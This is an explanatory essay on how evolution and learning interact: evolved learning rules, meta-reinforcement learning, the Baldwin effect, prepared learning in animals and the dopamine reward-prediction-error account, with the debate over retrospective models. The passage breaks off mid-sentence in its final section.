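# Whose goals does a learning brain pursue? Evolved plasticity, learned learning rules and agency

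## What does it mean for a learning rule to be learned?

Plasticity is the capacity of a nervous system to change with experience, chiefly by changing the strength of the connections between neurons. A learning rule is the procedure that turns experience into changes in later behaviour. An animal's first learning rules develop from genes shaped by natural selection. Some of what the animal learns then changes how it learns afterwards. Psychologists have studied this "learning to learn" since the mid-twentieth century. Machine-learning researchers, who build systems with a similar layered structure, call it meta-learning.

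A learned learner is a system whose way of learning came from an earlier or slower process. "Learned" is used a little loosely here because it has to cover natural selection, in which no individual learns anything and variants that reproduce more leave more copies. In each case, a slow process, the outer loop, shapes a faster learning process, the inner loop, which deals with the situation at hand. This layering makes it harder to say whose goals an animal pursues. When a bird searches for food, the goal might be the bird's own, or it might belong to the procedure that selection left in the bird's brain, or perhaps neither has goals in any serious sense.

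### Learning rules in neurons and in a simulation

Neurons pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. Regele-Blasco and Palmer (2024), in *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain*, define synaptic plasticity as a change in the strength of these connections that depends on activity. The best-known kind is named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Roughly, a connection strengthens when the sending neuron repeatedly helps to make the receiving neuron fire. In its standard form, this depends on timing within milliseconds. A more recently described kind, which physiologists first found in the hippocampus (a region important for memory and navigation), works over the seconds that behaviour usually takes, and a single trial can be enough. In a further kind, metaplasticity, past activity changes how readily a synapse will change in future.

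"The learning rule" of a brain is shorthand, because even a single neuron can follow more than one. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) found this in learning mice. Synapses on a neuron's upper branches strengthened when neighbouring synapses were active together, while synapses near its base strengthened when their activity coincided with the neuron's own firing. When the experimenters blocked that firing, strengthening decreased near the base but continued as before on the upper branches.

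In *The Evolution of Learning*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1990) used a small simulation to show how a rule of this sort could arise without a designer. Each artificial neural network had one layer of connections, whose weights began at random values. A 35-bit genome specified a formula for changing the weights, but not the weights themselves. The formula used only information available at the connection itself: the activity of the input, the activity of the output, the correct answer and the current weight. Networks using a given formula made ten passes through the examples of each of 20 tasks, and the formula's fitness was their accuracy at the end. A population of 40 formulas evolved over 1,000 generations, with fitter formulas leaving more copies, subject to recombination and mutation.

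The first formulas produced no real learning. After 1,000 generations the best formula in each of ten runs scored about 92% on average, where 50% is chance. In perhaps a fifth of all runs, selection arrived at a rule that engineers already knew, the delta rule:

$$\Delta w = \eta \, a \, (t - o)$$

Here $a$ is the activity of the input, $t$ the correct output, $o$ the actual output and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets how much one experience changes the weight. Each weight changes in proportion to the error and to the activity of its own input. The survey *Born to Learn* (2017) mentions a follow-up in which Fontanari and Meir restricted the weights to two values, and evolution produced a different rule that people had already designed by hand.

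The evolved formulas depended on how varied the tasks were. When Chalmers used a single task, they scored about 90% on it and 53% on new ones, so they were hardly learning rules, just indirect ways of building in one answer. With about ten tasks, the formulas did almost as well on new tasks as on the old ones. The experiment shows that selection can produce a learning rule, but not much more. Chalmers chose an encoding that could express the delta rule, and the genomes carried no information about the network's starting structure, whereas real genomes carry a great deal.

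### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Chalmers's networks received the correct answer after every attempt, but a foraging animal finds out only whether it got food. Reinforcement learning is the study of learning from that kind of feedback. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) explains it with a bird choosing where to look for worms. The bird's current situation is its state. Each action it can take, such as flying to another field, leads to a new state and some amount of reward, a single number that is high for worms and low for an empty field or a hawk. The bird's policy is its mapping from states to actions. The reward function determines which outcomes are rewarding, and by how much.

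Reward is immediate, and a bird that went only by immediate reward would never cross a bare field to reach a good one. Hence the further notion of value, which the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto defines as, roughly, the total reward that a learner can expect from a state onwards. Nothing in the environment supplies values directly. A learner has to estimate them, and a common way of doing so corrects the estimate a little after every step:

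$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha \, [\, r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \,]$$

$V(s)$ is the estimated value of the state the learner has just left, $r$ is the reward it received, and $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the state it has reached. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones, and $\alpha$ is again a learning rate. The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the old one. If a bird values a gap in a hedge at 2, finds no food there, and flies through to a field it values at 10, then with $\gamma$ at 0.9 the error is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the value of the gap rises to 2.7. Over enough visits, value spreads backwards from the worms to the places that lead to them.

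A learner is model-free if it acts on stored values of this kind without working out what its actions will lead to. It can choose quickly, but its stored values take a lot of experience to build up and become outdated when the world changes. A model-based learner acquires a model of how the environment behaves and uses it to work out the consequences of an action beforehand. Jensen shows the difference in a simulated grid in which the goal moved after 40 rounds. A model-based learner soon changed its route once it had the new rewards, while a learner with only its old values could not adjust in this way. However, model-based learning requires computation at the moment of choice, when an animal may not have time for it.

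### Learning in the weights and learning in the activity

All the learning described so far changes stored quantities, which in a network are usually the weights. But a network can also learn while every weight stays fixed, as the following example shows.

Jensen trained a recurrent network, whose units feed back into each other so that its activity carries traces of earlier inputs, on a gambling task with two levers. At the start of each round, the levers got new, random odds of paying out. The network's inputs were its last action, the reward that followed and the time. Over many rounds, an ordinary reinforcement-learning procedure adjusted the network's weights. The weights stayed fixed within each round, but the trained network still tried both levers and settled on the better one, taking longer when the odds were close. Its activity recorded which lever had paid, and its weights determined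 how it used that record. In this arrangement, called meta-reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning across many related tasks produces a second, faster reinforcement-learning procedure inside the trained system. The network is based on one that Jane Wang and colleagues published in 2018 to support their proposal that the prefrontal cortex learns in this way.

People seem to have both kinds of learning. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, give the example of a violinist who needed thousands of hours to master the violin but may quickly infer how a mandolin's strings are tuned when handed one for the first time. In their account, the two kinds interfere with each other. When activity alone solves a problem, the network makes few errors, and since errors drive changes in the weights, little of the solution lasts.

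*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* reports an experiment in which people could solve a task in two ways. Participants saw a ring of alternating pictures and numbers and had to give the number that belonged to one of the pictures. They could memorise the number for each picture, or they could notice that the answer was always three steps clockwise from the picture, a rule that would also work for rings they had never seen. People traded off the two strategies much as artificial networks did. However, the experiment compared only behaviour, which on its own is weak evidence about mechanism. The review *Learning and evolution* describes networks that Yamauchi and Beer evolved in 1995, which appeared to learn by reinforcement although their weights never changed.

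### Three nested loops

Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, divides biological learning into three nested timescales. Across generations, evolution captures features of the world that rarely vary, such as the basic physics of objects. Within a lifetime, an animal learns the general structure of the tasks it meets, such as how to navigate a city. Within a single task, it adapts quickly, as when a person looks for a particular restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Each slower process supplies expectations that speed up the next faster one. The terms "outer loop" and "inner loop" are therefore relative, because learning within a lifetime is the inner loop of evolution and the outer loop of adaptation to a single task.

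Place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in one particular spot, depend on both evolution and lifetime learning. The tendency to form them is innate, but the animal learns which spots they represent. Wang illustrates the next level, learning to learn, with a classic experiment that the psychologist Harry Harlow reported in 1949. Monkeys chose between two objects for six trials, then between two new objects, and so on. In each pair, the same object always hid the reward, wherever it stood. The best policy is to guess once and let the result decide every later choice. The monkeys learned to do this, but only after a great many pairs.

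Learning loops that run on the same timescale can use different mechanisms. Fast adaptation may rely on neural activity, but the hippocampal plasticity that needs only one trial is also fast, and it changes synapses. Slow processes differ from one another too. Natural selection keeps or discards whole ways of behaving. As Sutton and Barto point out, evolutionary methods make no use of which states an individual passed through or which actions it chose there, whereas learning within a lifetime uses those details. Models often blur these differences. In *Fast learning without synaptic plasticity in spiking neural networks*, a single training procedure stands in for evolution, development and earlier learning. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) objects to theories that fold these processes into one act of "optimizing". The objection matters here because whose goals a brain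 pursues may depend on which process those goals came from.

A woodpecker's search for food involves all three loops. *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation in animals* (Valone, 2024) describes an experiment by Lima in which wild downy woodpeckers fed at artificial patches with 24 covered holes each. Half of the patches were always empty. The others had food in all 24 holes, in 12 or in 6, depending on the environment a bird had trained in. A bird could not tell from the outside whether a patch was empty, so it had to decide after each hole whether to give up.

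Lima's experiment did not test evolution's part, so we can only infer that the birds arrived with bills fit for probing, nervous systems for which food is rewarding, and some capacity to register how food is distributed. The loop within a lifetime took weeks and dozens of patches, over which each bird learned what patches in its environment were like. The innermost loop ran inside a single patch, where every empty hole was evidence that the patch had no food. The strength of that evidence depended on what the bird had learned in the weeks before. After three empty holes, Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives a 10% chance of food in the patch if stocked patches are half full, and 29% if they are a quarter full. If stocked patches are completely full, one empty hole shows that the patch has no food. The most efficient bird would leave an empty patch after 1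 hole in the full environment, 3 in the half-full one and 6 in the quarter-full one. The real birds left after about 1, 4 and 6.

Bumblebees do something similar with much smaller brains. Biernaskie and colleagues trained some bees on patches where 5 of 12 artificial flowers held a reward, and others on patches where either 1 or 9 did. When every patch held 5, each reward made a bee more likely to leave, since one fewer remained. When patches held 1 or 9, bees were least likely to leave just after their second reward, when the patch had to be one with 9. Valone cautions that experiments like this did not test other ways of using the information, so the animals may use something simpler than Bayesian calculation. Either way, what the bees had learned about patches in general changed how they responded to each reward.

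### Whose goal is it?

The woodpecker at its patch behaves as if it were seeking food, and reinforcement learning calls something that pursues a goal an agent, but this technical term settles little. For Sutton and Barto, an agent is whatever selects actions to maximise reward, and it can be one component of a larger system, such as a unit that monitors a robot's battery. In an animal, their scheme places the muscles, skeleton and sense organs in the agent's environment. It also places the computation of reward there, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to alter it at will. The agent is therefore only part of the woodpecker, and the source of its goal lies outside that part. Sutton and Barto treat this boundary as a convention that can change with the purpose of the analysis.

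In the fuller sense, an agent is a system that acts for its own goals, and theories of agency disagree about what that takes. There are three candidate answers to whose goals a learning brain pursues. The goals may belong to the evolved learning rule, together with its reward function, and the woodpecker is the rule's means of achieving them. They may belong to the organism, and the rule helps the woodpecker pursue what it wants, as its bill does. Or they may belong to neither, and talk of goals is only a convenient way to describe what selection and learning have produced.

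Four tests help us compare the candidates. The first is whether the candidate represents a goal, meaning that something inside it stands for an outcome and steers behaviour towards that outcome. The second is whether it changes its methods when circumstances change, instead of repeating what used to work. The third is whether it forms a single unit rather than a loose collection of parts with separate effects. The fourth is whether its goal arose from its own history or something else put it there.

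## How does evolution shape what animals can learn, and how does learning shape evolution?

A woodpecker visits its first patch of holes with a nervous system that natural selection has shaped and that learns some things more easily than others. Learning also affects selection, because animals that learn something useful tend to leave more offspring. In 1896 James Mark Baldwin, Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Henry Fairfield Osborn independently proposed that a behaviour each generation has to learn can eventually become innate in this way. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect.

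### Learned first, innate later

Turney's *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* describes two opposing pressures on learning. Learning helps a population survive a change its genes have not prepared it for, because individuals whose innate behaviour is nearly right can learn the rest. But learning takes time and energy and involves mistakes. An animal that must learn by trial and error that snakes are dangerous may be killed before it does. If snakes stay dangerous for long enough, selection will favour individuals that avoid them from birth.

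The result resembles the inheritance of acquired characteristics, the theory now associated with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, but the mechanism is different. Turney's example is a short-necked animal that learns to stretch for the leaves of a tall tree. Lamarck believed that its offspring would be born with slightly longer necks. For that to happen, some process would have to work backwards from the stretched neck to the changes in DNA that would produce one. The Baldwin effect needs nothing of the kind. Offspring inherit only the ability to stretch, which keeps the population going, and in the meantime any animal that happens to be born with a longer neck has an advantage. (Baldwin also thought that the young could pick up habits directly from their elders, which he called "social heredity".)

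Genetic assimilation, an idea that goes back to a 1942 paper by the biologist Conrad Waddington, is a closer relative. At first, the environment triggers a change in a developing body. Selection then favours genes that make the change easier to trigger, until it appears without the trigger. For example, skin that thickens where something rubs it could evolve into skin that is thick from birth. The end point is much the same as in the Baldwin effect. However, a callus is a fixed response to rubbing, whereas a learner tries alternatives and keeps what works, so it needs some way of telling what works.

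### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

For most of a century the Baldwin effect was only a verbal argument. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) turned it into a deliberately extreme simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and the network is useless unless all 20 are right, so evolution has no gradual path to follow.

One gene controls each connection, and each gene comes in three forms, or alleles. Allele 1 sets the connection correctly, allele 0 sets it incorrectly, and allele ? leaves a switch for learning to set. Learning is as crude as it could be. The organism sets all its switches at random, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it hits on the right combination. If it succeeds on trial $g$, its fitness is

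$$w = 1 + 19\left(1 - \frac{g}{1000}\right)$$

An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with all 20 connections correct has a fitness of 20. Offspring inherit their parents' original alleles, including the question marks, but nothing the parents learned.

If an organism has ten correct alleles and ten plastic ones, a random setting of the plastic ones is right with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Over 1,000 trials, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%. Counting the failures, the organism's average fitness is about 7.9. If one more allele were correct instead of plastic, the chance of success would be 86% and the average fitness about 11.6. Without learning, neither organism would be fitter than the rest of the population, but with learning each additional correct allele raises average fitness, so selection can favor gradual improvements.

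Hinton and Nowlan started with 1,000 organisms whose alleles were 1, 0 and ? in the proportions 1:1:2. Only about three in such a population have no wrong allele, but that was enough for organisms that could learn the solution to take over quickly. Evolution without learning never found the solution.

Many of the question marks remained after the wrong alleles had disappeared, and Hinton and Nowlan explained why. An organism with a single plastic connection needs two trials on average to set it correctly, which gives it a fitness of 19.96 instead of 20. Even with three plastic connections, it needs only eight trials on average and loses less than 1% of its fitness. When learning is this quick, selection on the remaining genetic differences is so weak that chance can easily outweigh it in a population of 1,000.

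Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that the original simulation did not show the Baldwin effect, only that selection favours the ability to learn, which is unsurprising. For the learned solution to become innate, the question marks must also disappear. The simulation had no mutation, so once every organism carried a ? at the same position, a fully innate solution was impossible. In one run that Fontanari and Santos plotted, this happened at generation 91.

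They ran the simulation again, this time until all the organisms were genetically identical, and repeated it up to 100 million times for some settings. With 1,000 learning trials, the innate solution took over in 16.7% of runs, after 2,026 generations on average. Without learning, they estimated that it would take over in about 9 in 100 million runs, extrapolating from starting populations in which success was less rare. So learning made a practically impossible outcome fairly common, although most runs still ended without the innate solution.

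The size of the effect also depended on the settings. The innate solution did best with only around 250 learning trials. With far fewer trials, hardly any organism could learn, and with far more, learning was so easy that an innate solution offered little advantage. When plastic alleles were rare at the start, learning reduced the chance of an innate solution. Fontanari and Santos also doubt that nature contains many traits that are useless until complete. Hinton and Nowlan accepted that their result would matter little to a biologist who thinks evolution can usually take a gradual path anyway.

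### When the right answer varies

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation the right answer never changes, so an organism would always do best to have it built in. In *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018) evolved neural networks for tasks in which the right answer does change. In one task, a simulated cheetah had to run forwards in some episodes and backwards in others, and only the reward indicated which. The researchers compared three kinds of inheritance. Darwinian networks did not learn. Baldwinian networks learned during each episode but passed on the weights they were born with. Lamarckian networks passed on the weights they had learned.

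The Baldwinian cheetahs did best. The Lamarckian ones did worst because they got stuck running backwards in every episode. This comparison used only two runs of each, plus one Darwinian run. In a second task, where the required speed rose in small steps from one episode to the next, Lamarckian inheritance worked best because what a network had learned for one speed was a good start for the next.

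In the task with two directions, evolution could not have replaced learning with a fixed behaviour, because no fixed behaviour would be right in both kinds of episode. Instead, the learning rates evolved upwards, and a good starting point for learning became innate. This showed most clearly in a simpler task, where each network had to fit a wave of unknown height and position from ten points, with only five adjustments to its weights. After evolution, a network's output was already a wave before it had learned anything, though not yet the right one. Evolution changed the settings and starting point of a fixed learning rule here, whereas Chalmers's simulation had evolved the rule itself.

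### Prepared learning

Animals have biases of this sort too, which psychologists call prepared learning. In a 1966 experiment by John Garcia and Robert Koelling, rats learned to avoid a sweet-tasting liquid if it made them sick, but not if it was followed by an electric shock to the feet. Rats do not readily connect sickness with a light or a sound. This bias makes sense because what a rat ate is a much better guide to the cause of an illness than what it saw or heard. Rats can also connect a taste with sickness that comes hours later, whereas most associations need the two events to be close together in time (Lotem and Halpern, 2025, *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*).

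Explanations of this kind are easy to think of afterwards. The biologist Aimee Dunlap told her university's news service, UMSL (2014), that earlier explanations of prepared learning had been "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking". She and David Stephens tested the idea by letting fruit flies evolve. The review *Origins of Knowledge* describes how they paired an unpleasant taste with colours or smells and controlled how reliable each kind of cue was. After 40 generations, according to Lotem and Halpern, the flies had become more sensitive to the kind of cue that had been reliable for their ancestors.

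This is good evidence that a cue's reliability can by itself produce prepared learning, at least in flies. Follow-up work will be harder because Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved populations when it shut during the pandemic, according to *experimental evolution of cognition* on its website, Cognition on the Wing. The group is still analyzing the data it had collected.

### Does learning speed up the evolution of instinct?

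Fruit flies have also provided the most direct test of the Baldwin effect. That test grew out of an experiment on whether better learning would evolve at all. Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, let flies lay their eggs on either orange or pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one of the two contained bitter quinine. Mery then replaced both with fresh jelly without quinine, and bred the next generation from eggs laid three to six hours later on the fruit that had not contained quinine. The fruit with quinine alternated from one generation to the next, so a fixed preference for either fruit gave no advantage.

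Eight populations of 150 flies evolved under these conditions, alongside eight control populations that were never exposed to quinine. From about generation 15, the selected flies clearly avoided whichever fruit had been bitter. In later tests they learned from a single 45-minute exposure, while the controls needed 135 to 225 minutes. The selected flies still remembered after three hours, whereas the controls showed no sign of memory after two. The selected flies also did better with apple and tomato, which were new to them. With enough training the controls caught up, so selection had made learning faster and longer-lasting but had not improved how well the flies could eventually learn.

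Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, then kept the correct choice constant, as Hinton and Nowlan had. Some populations always had to lay their eggs on orange, and others on pineapple. Within each group, some populations could first learn from quinine in the wrong fruit, and others could not. Over 47 generations, the populations with a chance to learn became better at learning, even though a fixed preference would have served them just as well. Biologists had usually assumed that learning evolves only where conditions vary.

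Learning sped up the evolution of innate preference in the pineapple populations, as Baldwin would have predicted, but slowed it in the orange populations. At the start, flies laid 58% of their eggs on orange. By generation 46, untrained flies from the pineapple populations that had been able to learn laid 45–52% of their eggs on pineapple, compared with 41–43% for those from pineapple populations that had not.

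Mery and Kawecki suggest that the result depends on which flies learning helps most. If it mainly helps flies with a weak innate preference, it makes flies with good and bad genes behave more alike and so weakens selection between them, but if it mainly helps flies that already tend to make the right choice, it magnifies the difference. They had no data to test this. There are other reasons for caution. An insecticide accident at generation 27 wiped out 14 of the 39 populations. The pineapple populations, which had received a lesson in avoiding orange every generation, also showed hardly any response to it at the stage that affected breeding. It is hard to see how learning could have strengthened their instinct if they were barely using it. Mery and Kawecki suggest that the response may have been too weak to detect but still strong enough to affect selection, or that the flies may have responded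 more to the lesson early in the experiment, when most of the evolution took place.

### The price of learning

The wild flies that started these experiments had enough genetic variation to evolve much better learning, but they had not done so. An obvious explanation is that learning has drawbacks. Mery found that larvae from the better-learning populations did worse in competition with other larvae, a disadvantage that doesn't depend on whether a fly ever learns anything. He also found that adult flies that had to learn every day laid fewer eggs than flies with nothing to learn. Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found a trade-off with lifespan. Flies from populations bred for long life learned almost 40% less well when young.

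The drawbacks of better learning are not always so easy to find. Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, studied parasitic wasps after ten generations of selection for quickly associating a colour with food. On a scale where 0 means no learning and 100 means perfect choices, the selected wasps improved from 23 to 34. They did not differ significantly from control wasps in lifespan, fat reserves, body size, eggs or offspring. When selection stopped, their advantage shrank, but part of it remained 22 generations later, so any drawback was probably small. However, the study could have missed a moderate effect on lifespan, because the estimated death rate of the selected wasps was 22% higher, with a margin of error from 12% lower to 69% higher.

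Selection for learning can also fail. In *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, Hamlin, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained flies to associate one of two smells with sugar, then released them at the bottom of a Y-shaped maze with one smell in each upper arm. Flies could breed only if they entered the correct arm both straight after training and four hours later. After ten generations, 52% of the selected flies that made a choice in the first test chose correctly, against 51% of the controls. Selection did change their climbing, as 75% of the selected flies left the starting chamber in the same test, compared with 52% of the controls.

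The reason is probably that little of the variation in learning was genetic. Hamlin and colleagues estimated that genes accounted for about 7% of the variation in learning scores, but 61% of the variation in climbing. The flies' choices were so close to chance that a correct one was weak evidence of learning, whereas every fly that passed had climbed. Selection favors any trait that helps an animal pass the test, which can include traits the experimenter did not intend to select.

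### The learner has to recognise success

Hinton and Nowlan point out in a footnote that their organisms must be able to tell when they have found the right network, because they stop guessing at that point. Without this ability, learning would be useless. The Baldwin effect depends on the ability, so it cannot explain where it came from. Selection must have supplied it earlier, for instance as a reward function. Hinton and Nowlan conclude that some traits that genes now specify may once have been "behavioral goals of the organism's ancestors".

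Mery and Kawecki's flies are a small-scale example. From the first generation, they laid less than 2% of their eggs on jelly containing quinine. This aversion to bitterness predated the experiment and gave the flies their standard of success. Selection then changed both how well they learned which fruit to avoid and which fruit they preferred without training.

Animals never use fitness itself as the standard of success when they learn. As Turney points out, no animal can work out whether an action will increase its number of descendants, so animals pursue simpler things, such as sweet and fatty food, which serve fitness only in the right environment. Selection put that standard in the evolved learning rule and its reward function, which may be a reason to say that the goals belong to them. But according to the footnote, influence can also run in the other direction. If ancestors kept pursuing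 some outcome, and learned how to get it, their efforts helped to determine which behaviours selection later made innate.

The simulated organism fails the first of the four tests, representing a goal, because nothing inside it stands for the right network before it finds that network. It guesses at random until a guess works, then stops. A fly that avoids pineapple hours after tasting quinine there has at least kept something from the experience. But the experiments recorded only where the fly laid its eggs, so we can't tell from them whether it anticipated bitterness or had simply become less inclined to land on that fruit.

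## What did evolution build into the dopamine system?

Mery and Kawecki's flies could learn which fruit to avoid because bitterness already counted as bad for them. In vertebrates, the best-studied system for registering success and failure depends on dopamine. Dopamine is a neuromodulator, a chemical that certain neurons release widely in the brain and that changes how other neurons respond and learn. Many dopamine neurons lie in the midbrain and release dopamine in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. On the standard account, these neurons signal a reward prediction error, which changes connections in the striatum so that the animal tends to get more reward in future.

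### Learning from surprise

The account goes back to a puzzle about rats. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that one signal meant an electric shock, then gave them the same shock after that signal and a new one together. The rats learned next to nothing about the new signal, although a shock had followed it every time. Kamin called this blocking, and argued that animals learn only when something surprises them. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace how Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into a formula in 1972, and how Sutton and Barto extended it in the 1980s from whole trials to successive moments. The error in their temporal-difference rule is the one that the bird at the hedge illustrated, written here as $\delta_t$ for each moment $t$:

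$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets juice worth 10. For simplicity, let the discount factor $\gamma$ be 1 and the learning rate 0.5, and assume the tone is so unpredictable that waiting for it has a value of 0. When the tone sounds, the error is the tone's current value minus 0. When the juice arrives, the error is 10 minus the tone's value, and half of that error is added to the tone's value for the next trial.

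| Trial | Value of the tone | Error at the tone | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 1.25 |
| After many | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The error now occurs at the tone instead of at the juice. If the juice then doesn't come, the error at the time it was expected is 0 − 10 = −10.

In 1996 Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski proposed that dopamine neurons transmit an error of this kind. A year later Wolfram Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared the theory with recordings from macaques. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted reward, fired at their usual rate when an expected reward arrived, and fired less when it failed to arrive. Many later experiments have found the same pattern. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals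 during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025), mice learned that an odour predicted water. Over five sessions, their dopamine response to the water shrank and their response to the odour grew.

The next step takes place in the striatum, where neurons receive information about the animal's situation from the cortex. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* explains that dopamine affects how the connections from the cortex to these neurons change. Roughly, a burst of dopamine strengthens connections that have just helped to produce an action, making the animal more likely to repeat it in the same situation. A dip has the opposite effect.

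Recordings alone cannot show that dopamine causes learning. Steinberg and colleagues tested this in 2013 by repeating the blocking experiment in rats whose dopamine neurons they could switch on with light. When they switched the neurons on as the expected reward arrived, the rats learned about the cue, which blocking would otherwise have prevented. When other experimenters briefly silenced dopamine neurons, the animals learned as though a reward had failed to arrive.

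In *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, Schultz (2024) points out that a reward stops causing a burst of dopamine once it becomes routine, because the error compares the reward with what the animal expected. Only a better reward will cause another burst, so an animal that learns from these bursts will keep moving towards better rewards. Schultz thinks this is useful in daily life and for evolutionary success, but that it may also make us restless and greedy.

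### How old is it?

The lamprey, a jawless fish, belongs to a line that split from the other vertebrates about 560 million years ago. Its basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum, are surprisingly like ours. *The Dopamine System and Automatization of Movement Sequences* (Alm, 2021) gives the example of two pathways out of the striatum, one that starts particular movements and one that holds movement back. In both lampreys and humans, dopamine excites the first through one type of receptor and inhibits the second through another. One difference, according to *The Dopamine D2 Receptor Gene in Lamprey, Its Expression in the Striatum*, is that two parts of the basal ganglia are separate in mammals but intermingled in lampreys and birds.

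This is good evidence that the anatomy is very old, but to learn what the neurons signal, we need recordings from more species. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Encoding of Reward Prediction Error Signals*, recorded from the midbrain of three pigeons as they learned to peck a green key for food and ignore a red one. Early in training, activity changed most when the food came. As the birds improved, the change moved to when the green light appeared. But the electrodes picked up the pooled activity of many neurons, and the researchers could not tell which ones released dopamine, so this is suggestive at best. Earlier researchers had found dopamine neurons in songbirds that signal errors in the bird's own singing, where the "reward" is apparently how well the song came out rather than food.

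Dopamine's role seems to vary among insects. In crickets and honey bees, learning about rewards seems to depend on octopamine, while dopamine handles punishment. In fruit flies, separate groups of dopamine neurons seem to handle both. *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning* (Terao and Mizunami, 2017) nevertheless provides evidence that crickets learn from prediction errors. Terao and Mizunami gave crickets a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, then paired an odour with unpleasant salt water six times. The next day, after the drug had worn off, the crickets did not learn to avoid the odour from two more pairings, which are normally enough. Terao and Mizunami propose that the drug, by blocking dopamine's effect, had kept the crickets from learning to avoid the odour but not from learning to expect the salt water. On this explanation, they learned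 nothing on the second day because the salt water no longer surprised them.

Terao and Mizunami inferred the error signal from behaviour rather than recording it. If they are right, learning from prediction errors is more widespread than the use of any one chemical to signal them. Either a common ancestor of insects and vertebrates already learned this way and the chemistry later changed, or this kind of learning evolved more than once. We cannot tell which from the lamprey evidence, since it concerns only vertebrates.

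### What does dopamine signal?

The prediction-error account looks forward: given this tone, how much reward is coming? Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that animals mainly look back. Rewards are rarer than sights and sounds, so it may be easier to wait for a reward and then ask what came before it. Bayes' theorem converts the answer into a prediction:

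$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{tone}) = P(\text{tone} \mid \text{reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{tone})}$$

If a tone precedes every reward but tones are ten times as common as rewards, the backward association (how often a reward was preceded by a tone) is 100%, and the forward association (how often a tone is followed by a reward) is 10%. In this retrospective model, dopamine signals that an event's cause is worth finding.

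The two theories predict the same results for most of the classic experiments, so Jeong and colleagues devised eleven tests for which the predictions should differ. In the first, mice that had never tasted sucrose received drops of it at random, every 12 seconds on average. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the dopamine response should have been largest at the start and declined a little as the mice came to expect sucrose in that place. Instead it grew in every mouse. In another test, two cues preceded the reward in sequence, and the experimenters suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. A standard temporal-difference model predicted that the mice would not learn, but they all did. All eleven results favoured the retrospective model. However, Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction-error model can fit almost any result if its users can freely choose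 which "states" the animal distinguishes.

Qian and colleagues' reply depends on those states. Their mice learned that an odour led to water 75% of the time. One group then also received free water between trials, and another received the same amount of extra water but always after a different odour. The first group licked less to the original odour, and its dopamine response fell. The second group kept licking about as much, and its dopamine response fell much less. The retrospective model predicts a similar fall in both groups, because the original odour precedes the same share of rewards in each. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of the model's settings, and none reproduced the difference.

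A temporal-difference model can reproduce this result if it treats the time between trials as a state with its own value. In the monkey example, if free juice raised the value of waiting from 0 to 4, the error at the tone would fall from 10 to 6. When another odour announces the extra water, a mouse that smells nothing has less reason to expect water soon, so waiting gains less value. Qian and colleagues also trained recurrent networks to predict reward using temporal-difference errors, and the networks arrived at similar states without anyone specifying them, so these states need not be an example of the freedom Jeong and colleagues complained of. The dopamine comparison used only eight mice in one group and five in the other.

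Two studies from 2026 strengthen the other side. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a preprint, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) taught mice that each of two tones led to sucrose half the time. They then played the first tone without sucrose until the mice stopped responding to it. Mice that received no sucrose during this period later relearned the tone within a few trials, so the memory had survived. Mice that received sucrose after the second tone during this period relearned the first as slowly as if it were new, and 40% never did. The retrospective model predicts this, because in that model only a reward without the first tone can weaken the record that the tone comes before rewards. Relearning was slow even when the sucrose came days after the mice had stopped responding to the first tone, but not when the experimenters suppressed dopamine neurons as the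 sucrose arrived.

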